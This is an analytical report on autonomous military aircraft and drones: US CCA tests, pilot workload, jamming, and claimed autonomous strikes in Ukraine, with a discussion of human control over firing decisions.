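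DARPA and the Air Force next put such software into a real jet, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 whose computers can imitate other aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023 it made 21 test flights for the programme, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In 2023 it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with the aircraft approaching each other nose to nose.

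Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the software off, though DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. They could not have prevented every accident. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in about 1.1 seconds, less time than an alert motorist needs to react and brake. At the closest point, safety depended mainly on the limits that engineers had put into the software.

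DARPA did not disclose who won, so the flights are evidence that software can dogfight in a real aircraft without breaking safety rules, but not that it fights better than a person.

Later flights partly addressed the problem of perfect information. In April 2026, the X-62A used an infrared sensor to find and follow a piloted T-38, and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights under software control, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. But the T-38 is a training jet, and an enemy fighter would try to deceive the sensor.

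### Measuring a pilot's trust

DARPA also wanted to know whether pilots would trust the software enough to focus on something else. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted a small L-29 jet with sensors that recorded a pilot's physical responses. The pilot sat in the back and managed a simulated battle on a screen. A safety pilot in front moved the controls as the software directed, so that the software seemed to be flying the jet.

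The researchers compared how long the pilot spent looking out of the window to check on the aircraft with how long the pilot spent on the battle. Less checking suggested more trust. DARPA's 2021 description of this work explained the method but gave no results.

Measuring pilots' attention is better than asking whether they trust the machine, since people may not act the way they say they do. But a high trust score is not necessarily good. By this measure, Rafaela Vasquez showed trust in Uber's car whenever she looked down, about a third of the drive. A more useful test would give pilots software that sometimes fails and measure whether they check it more often in situations where it is unreliable.

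### How a pilot gives orders

In October 2025, General Atomics paid for a flight over Nevada in which an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to control one of the company's older drones, an MQ-20 Avenger. A year later, the Air Force had an F-22 pilot direct a YFQ-44A over California. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) also reported this test.

The pilot sent tactical commands and changed the drone's tasks during the flight. The drone's software chose its path, speed, height and manoeuvres, and carried out simulated combat tasks, according to Chip.pl's *Wystarczyło wydać rozkaz. Pilot myśliwca zrobił coś wyjątkowego z wojskowym dronem* (2026). Unlike a Reaper's crew, who do little besides fly the drone, a fighter pilot has another aircraft to fly, so the orders have to be short.

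Firing a weapon needs a separate decision. On 15 July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a target that existed only in the computers. The drone's software received the target data, and a human operator then authorised the shot. The Air Force said that this authority always stays with a person. A YFQ-42A later fired the same type of missile from its internal weapons bay (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*). These shots showed that the drones can release a missile safely, but because there was no real aircraft to hit, the tests could not show that the drones would identify an enemy correctly.

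### An escort mission

The Air Force has not published its tactics for CCAs, so this example is hypothetical but based on the tests. An F-22 pilot and two Furies escort a surveillance aircraft along a hostile coast.

| Stage | What people do | What the mission software does | What the flight software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set the route, the area the drones may enter, their fuel reserve, the rules for firing and the lost-link plan | Stores the tasks and limits | Stores the aircraft's weight and balance with missiles loaded |
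| Take-off | Ground crew launch the drones and hand them to the F-22 pilot | Flies to the meeting point | Controls the take-off and climb |
| Escort | The pilot orders the drones to search 20 miles ahead | Divides the area between them | Holds the course and speed |
| Unknown aircraft | The pilot decides whether it is hostile | Tracks it and moves into position | Makes the turns |
| Attack | The pilot authorises one shot | Passes target data to the missile | Keeps the drone steady as the missile leaves |
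| Lost link | Nobody can send new orders | Follows the lost-link plan | Keeps the drone flying |
| Return | Ground crew take the drones back and inspect them | Picks the route home | Lands |

Flying drones 20 miles ahead of an F-22 is useful mainly because it gives the pilot more time. If an enemy fighter approaches at a closing speed of 1,200 mph, or 20 miles a minute, the drones can report it about a minute before the F-22 could detect it with the same sensor.

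The pilot might spend that minute deciding whether the aircraft is hostile, relying mostly on the drones' reports. If the drones have mistaken an airliner for a bomber, requiring the pilot's approval adds little protection unless another source contradicts the drones. The pilot could then become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision that the software had largely shaped. Showing the pilot how certain the identification is, and where it came from, would make the mistake easier to spot.

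Ground crews will do much of the work before and after each flight. In an April 2026 exercise, Air Force personnel rather than Anduril's engineers ran every YFQ-44A flight, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. This was an important test because the Air Force is already short of people. In fiscal 2024 it had 1,900 fewer pilots than the 19,136 it needed. CCAs add aircraft without requiring more pilots, but, like the Predator, they still need mechanics, planners and people to load weapons.

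### How many drones one pilot can direct

Planners assumed two drones per fighter. Other proposals have ranged from three to eight, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). The flight tests offer little help in choosing among these numbers, because the F-22 pilot in October 2026 directed only one drone, and the Air Force did not disclose how often the pilot had to intervene or how hard the work was.

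On 26 October, several CCAs flew in formation and practised tactics against distant aircraft for the first time (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Shield AI, which supplied the software, did not say how many took part. If drones can coordinate with one another, a pilot can give one order to a group instead of ordering each drone separately, which should raise the limit on how many drones one pilot can direct.

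In a 2007 simulator experiment, Missy Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked people to redirect missiles in flight to new targets. The participants coped with 8 or 12 missiles but did significantly worse with 16. They had no aircraft of their own to fly, and nobody was shooting at them, so a fighter pilot's limit is probably much lower.

The fan-out formula assumes that overseeing vehicles is a person's whole job. For a fighter pilot, it is more useful to ask how much attention is left over. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

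- On a quiet stretch, the pilot can spare 30 seconds of every minute, and each drone needs 5. The pilot can direct 30 ÷ 5 = 6 drones.
- In a fight, the pilot can spare 10 seconds of every minute, and each drone needs 10. The pilot can direct one.

The number of drones a pilot can supervise on the way to the target may therefore be too many in combat. The Air Force should set the number by what a pilot can handle in combat, or let someone else take over the extra drones.

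Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, raised the same worry on 1 December 2026. He said that information already overwhelms operators, and that once all the drones are connected, "we risk drowning people in the data". He proposed making the pilot's decisions simple and intuitive, with the complexity hidden as it is on a phone, and finding the mistakes in simulators first. That is sensible, but a simple display can also hide uncertainty that the pilot needs to know about before authorising a shot. The Air Force had ordered the aircraft into production six months before Cropsey spoke, so work on the interface now lags behind the aircraft.

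### Permission to fire when the enemy is jamming

An F-22 carries six AIM-120 missiles, and a Fury should eventually carry up to four. Chip.pl calculated that a pilot with two Furies would have 14 missiles instead of six. But if an enemy jammed the links to both drones, the pilot would be unable to use eight of them.

The Air Force relies on the drones' autonomy to keep them useful without constant contact. The controlling pilot is also nearby, and a strong signal over a short distance is harder to jam than a weak one from a satellite. The service has not disclosed what a CCA does when its link fails. Chip.pl expects it to keep flying safely and carry out some earlier instructions, though it would receive no new target data.

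If a person must authorise each shot, a drone that loses contact has to hold its fire, however good its flying software is. The pilot could authorise an attack on a particular group of aircraft before the link fails, which the directive allows, but the situation may change within seconds. The remaining option is to let the drone choose targets by itself, and the Pentagon would then have to review it as an autonomous weapon.

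Holding fire is the better rule for now, because no published test has shown that a CCA can reliably tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly or civilian one. But the more missiles the Air Force puts on drones, the more it loses by keeping that rule. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress weigh the risks and benefits of relying more on autonomy, since future CCAs may react faster than their human operators. Congress should do this before the Air Force has 500 CCAs.

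### Australia's Ghost Bat

Australia began earlier with a similar aircraft, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed there and first flew in 2021. In tests in 2025, one operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft directed two real Ghost Bats and a simulated one at the same time. That December, a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with an AIM-120 missile. A piloted F/A-18F found the target, and the E-7A's crew authorised the shot.

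The Australian test was more demanding than the American ones because the missile had to hit a target. The work is also easier for the E-7A's operators, who sit at consoles while someone else flies and can give the drones far more attention than an F-22 pilot can. But the E-7A is a converted airliner and has to stay well away from enemy fighters, which makes its link to the drones longer and easier to jam.

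The Air Force can use more than one of these arrangements. It already wants operators in the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps to be able to pass control of drones to one another. An operator in a larger aircraft could direct most of the drones on the way to the fight, and the fighter pilot could take control of one or two when the link from the larger aircraft became unreliable.

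## Drones and ground robots in the war in Ukraine

Jamming is routine in Ukraine, so both armies have had to work out during the war what their drones should do when the enemy jams their links, which the US Air Force still has time to decide. Their most common weapon, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, is far simpler than a CCA. It is a small aircraft with an explosive charge that a pilot steers into a target while watching video from its camera.

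### Jamming and the last few seconds

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone cannot receive its pilot's commands or the pilot cannot see its video. Much of what is publicly known about how jamming has changed drones comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published the study.

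Large Russian jammers disrupt wide areas, while portable ones protect a single valuable target out to 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 60 mph takes about nine seconds to cross the last 250 metres. If it depends on remote piloting, nobody is steering it during that time, when accuracy matters most.

Jamming, hills and buildings can all block the radio signals between pilots and drones, and Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones. Pilots also told Bondar of signal delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 30 mph moves 88 to 132 feet.

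Onboard guidance lets a drone complete the last part of its flight even if jamming cuts its link to the pilot. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of a target and selects the target on the screen. A small computer then keeps the target in the camera's view and steers the drone towards it.

Some drones avoid radio jamming by using a fibre-optic cable. The drone trails the thin cable back towards its pilot, and commands and video travel through it as light. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reported that both sides adopted fibre-optic control before turning to AI targeting, and that ways to disrupt it were already in development. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. Each drone also still needs a skilled pilot until impact.

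A cable clearly allows better human oversight than onboard guidance. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target, a pilot with a cable can see it and turn the drone away, whereas a pilot relying on onboard guidance may already have lost both the video feed and the ability to intervene.

### Who does what in an attack

The table divides a drone attack into its stages. The second column describes drones in wide use, and the third describes the reported trials.

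| Stage | Common use | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | A person | A person |
| Navigation | The pilot, sometimes with software that can hold a course without GPS | Software |
| Search | The pilot watches the video; software may mark likely targets | Software, in a place that people chose |
| Target choice | The pilot | Software, from types of object it has learned to recognise |
| Final approach | Software on drones that have it; otherwise the pilot | Software |
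| Impact | The charge explodes when the drone hits | The same |
| Last human decision | Selecting the target, or steering until impact | Launching the drone |

During a single attack with onboard guidance, the pilot can be in, on and out of the loop. The pilot is in the loop when selecting the target, on the loop while the link lasts and the attack can still be called off, and out of the loop once the drone enters the jammed area. Bondar reported that software could typically lock on from about a kilometre away in combat, which is about 37 seconds before impact at 60 mph. The pilot's information is therefore fairly recent, but someone could still walk out of a house in that time.

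In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, the drones did slightly more on their own. According to Just Security, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then adjust their flight after losing the signal and use onboard vision to identify and rank targets. Parked military aircraft are easier targets for such a system than vehicles on a road because they don't move and few other things look like them.

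### How often the drones hit

The main argument for automating the final approach is that more drones hit their targets. CSIS says automation raises the success rate from about 10 to 20% to about 70 to 80%, a claim Breaking Defense (2025) repeated the day the study was published. Frontline operators in the CSIS study put the success rate at 10 to 15% for most small, cheap drones, but 30 to 50% for highly skilled pilots.

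The benefit depends heavily on who would otherwise be flying:

- For a pilot who succeeds 10% of the time, a rate of 70 to 80% is a seven- or eightfold improvement.
- For one who succeeds 20% of the time, it is about a fourfold improvement, which is close to CSIS's summary that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed".
- For an expert who succeeds 50% of the time, it is an improvement of about a half.

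Judging by these figures, the software mostly helps ordinary pilots. This matters a great deal to an army short of people, because soldiers can learn the automated features in half an hour to a day. But soldiers trained this way have the weakness Bainbridge identified, and may be unable to fly the last stretch by hand when fog or camouflage makes the software fail.

CSIS also says that a unit may need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the other figures, since a 12% success rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75% rate means about 1.3. But it doesn't confirm them, because all of these figures come from the same research.

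Bondar based the study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who sell the guidance systems. Nobody has published a test of guided and unguided drones against comparable targets. Units may also have given their better drones to their better crews. It is unclear from the summary figures whether the success rate covers all drones launched or only those whose software locked on. If a quarter of drones never locked on, a 75% success rate among the rest would be 56% of all drones launched.

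Still, the software plausibly helps a lot because it removes a known cause of failure, though the size of the benefit is much less certain. A high hit rate also doesn't mean that the drones hit the right things. CSIS counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a hit, and the figures don't measure how often the target was a mistake.

### What Ukraine buys

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about one in 200 of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The military buys guidance modules as separate products that units can add to many kinds of drone, which would make it easier to expand their use quickly. Developers use free software and small AI models that run on cheap chips, since most of the drones will fly only once.

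They also retrain the models often, because Russian forces keep changing their decoys and camouflage. Each update can change what a drone recognises as a target, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* similarly argues that any certificate for a weapon that kept learning after deployment could soon be out of date. None of the drones reported in Ukraine is known to learn in this way.

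Skydio, an American manufacturer, told Bondar that it had designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, for places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where enemies did little jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming quickly gave it a poor reputation in Ukraine. Skydio's staff visited the country more than 30 times while developing a replacement that can resist jamming and fly without GPS. The company has since sent Ukraine about 1,000 drones, mostly for reconnaissance.

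Ukraine has made these purchases far more out of need than to meet any target for the share of uncrewed vehicles. It has fewer soldiers than Russia, and its forces want machines to replace people in direct combat wherever possible. According to Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*, Mykhailo Fedorov credited drones with roughly 95% of Russian casualties at the front. Fedorov built up Ukraine's drone programme and was defence minister for six months until July 2026, and he was defending his own record. His figure is well above the 70% estimate in the Reuters report on the Pentagon's new command.

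### Russia's V2U

Claims that drones in Ukraine choose their own targets are harder to check than claims about hit rates, because a strike looks much the same to an observer whether a person or the drone chose the target. According to Just Security, autonomous weapons arguably date back to the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy could detect and attack radars.

Russia began using a drone known as the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence called it autonomous and said it could find and attack targets without an operator. The physical evidence consists of recovered parts, including a small Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition software. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes these parts second-hand. Ukrainian intelligence concluded that the drone finds its way by comparing camera images with stored pictures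 of the ground, probably because jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable.

This is good evidence that the V2U can navigate alone, but weaker evidence that it chooses its own targets, because the same computer could follow a target that a person had selected. The parts also include a wireless adapter, so the hardware does not rule out a link to an operator. The agency did not link its description to a specific strike in which the drone was shown to have chosen the target.

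### Ukraine's "Terminator" test

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that autonomous Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier. Its source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer who said he had supplied the technology. According to his account in HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, a unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar sent ten quadcopters towards the front. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they searched an area and attacked whatever they found. They had no link to anyone and sent back no video.

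Piloted drones later found what Kokhanovskyi described as a couple of soldiers and a truck. No recording shows the attack, and he did not oversee the test himself. The claim that the drones being tested killed the soldiers is therefore inferred from bodies found in an area of heavy fighting, where artillery or an ordinary drone could also have killed them. The date is also vague, since Ukraine's main counter-offensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

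Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) said that the manufacturer had "confirmed" the deaths, which is too strong for an account by someone who wasn't there. The journal also called the account the most concrete confirmation yet "if true", which is fairer. Bondar wrote in 2025 that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, and she told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" had not been deployed there. Her interviews could easily have missed a single secret test.

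If Kokhanovskyi's account is right, the test was not a great military success. Even if a different drone hit each soldier and the truck, only three of the ten drones hit anything. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування* reports Ars Technica's points that nobody knows how these drones compared with piloted ones and that such attacks risk killing civilians or friendly troops. The last human decision came at least ten minutes before any death, so whoever launched the drones could not have known whether the people in the area would be fighting, wounded or surrendering when the drones arrived. Kokhanovskyi said that Ukraine never adopted the system.

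### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented claim concerns a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The attack killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an AI system had guided the drone by itself, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarised the evidence.

Reporters saw and photographed two drones of the same kind that had failed to explode in the attack. Each contained an Nvidia minicomputer, which the company identified from the photographs. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

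Other evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who said that the drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. They said they found pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the software could recognise on an unencrypted computer from the attack. Ukraine also said that Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May.

The missing antennas, the computer, the stored pictures and the code together make a convincing case that nobody was steering the drone. The missing antennas alone would not prove this, since a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable does not need them either. Investigators inferred that the software had picked out propane tanks at the station. But according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get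 around a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target. The identity of that target is therefore the least certain part of the account.

Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The phrase "fully autonomous" in the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, needs qualifying, because people had chosen the petrol station and the software chose at most which part of it to hit. Whoever sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city could foresee that it might kill the people there, and is responsible for that whichever tank the software selected. Autonomy did make the attack worse, because nobody could see Bubynets and the others through the camera and turn the drone away.

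### Ground robots

FPV drones have made roads near the front so dangerous that both armies increasingly send robots along them. The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative* reports that armies need ground robots mainly to carry supplies, but also to bring back the wounded.

Some Ukrainian units have used machine guns mounted on ground robots since 2024, and *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) includes a photograph of one. The gunner aims it with a tablet from a dugout, sometimes hundreds of metres away. This is safer than standing behind the gun, but the gunner is still near the front and needs food, shelter and charged batteries.

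The total number of ground robots in service is unclear. In one of the best-known operations, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns while the drones supported them. The attack destroyed Russian positions, and the surviving robots drove back behind Ukrainian lines.

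People steered all of these machines remotely, so a unit needs at least one person for each moving robot. A robot with a gun may need a second person, as the US Army's cancelled Robotic Combat Vehicle did.

CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to apply autonomous navigation on the ground. A ground robot faces more obstacles than a flying drone, including mud, craters, wire and rubble, and its camera sees them from close to the ground. Its radio link is also worse, because rises in the land obstruct the signal. A supply robot cannot stop and wait for help as a driverless taxi can, because in the open it is an easy target for drones. If it is carrying a wounded soldier, someone may have to go out and retrieve both.

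Units plan around these limits by using robots for single tasks and people for the rest. A robot can carry ammunition to a trench or help drive the enemy out of one, but soldiers still have to go in and occupy it. To change this, Fedorov launched a private initiative called the Army of Robots in September 2026. It aims to have a humanoid robot kill an enemy soldier within six months and to carry out a successful assault without infantry within a year. Achieving the first goal would show little about whether such a robot could hold a trench for a week. The second looks much like what happened at Lyptsi, unless Fedorov also means holding the position afterwards.

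### Keeping a person in the decision

Ukrainian officers say the rule is that a person makes the final decision to strike. According to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Major Danylo Polozhukhno of a 3rd Army Corps drone unit said that the unit's drones can lock on to targets and steer themselves over the last few metres, but that it does not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator. This keeps responsibility fairly clear, because the operator answers for choosing the target and the commander answers for ordering the mission and taking precautions to protect civilians.

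The rule's legal basis is less clear. RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* says that the government and defence ministry officially forbid the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. HuffPost Greece also reports the ban, citing sources at the press event where Kokhanovskyi spoke, and adds that the government was discussing with manufacturers whether to relax it. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had not formally defined autonomous weapons in law or policy, which would make such a ban hard to apply to borderline cases.

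Ukraine also appears to be testing what the rule forbids. According to Meduza, Fedorov told The New York Times in July that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. There have been no reports of deaths from those tests. The ban may have an exception for trials, or it may be only a practice that commanders can set aside. The government should say which, because a soldier who launches one of these drones needs to know whether it is an authorised test or a breach of orders.

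Even where a person must approve every attack, automation can leave very little time for judgement. Kokhanovskyi's company, Aero Center, is developing an air defence system called ALITA, with 64 interceptor drones and a crew of two. The interceptors would launch automatically, and an operator would give the final command to destroy each target. If each approval took ten seconds, two people working without a break would need more than five minutes to approve all 64. Against a large raid, they would have to approve attacks faster than they could check the targets. The risk to people is lower than in a ground attack, because most of the targets would be drones with nobody on board, but the system is also meant to attack helicopters, which carry crews.

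Fedorov thinks Ukraine should build autonomous weapons first and regulate them afterwards. In an interview with The Washington Post, which Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA* carried in Spanish, he argued that Ukraine is fighting for survival and that Russia will not wait. His fear about Russia is reasonable, given the evidence from Zaporizhzhia. But he also said that the change will be practically irreversible once the first robots are deployed, in which case later rules may have little effect.

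His argument also depends on how much an army gains by letting the machine choose the target. Most of the improvement that CSIS reported comes from automating the final approach, after a person has chosen the target. Letting the machine choose would help mainly where jamming cuts the link before the target comes into view, or where there are too few operators. These advantages are real but much narrower than those of drones in general, and they come with the risk of killing the wrong people.

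When a drone kills civilians by mistake, investigators will need to know what its software was programmed to find. In Zaporizhzhia they could find out because the Russians had left the computer unencrypted. Ukraine encrypts its own targeting software so that Russia cannot copy it, which is sensible in wartime. But if a Ukrainian drone made such a strike, outside investigators would probably need Ukraine's help to read the evidence.
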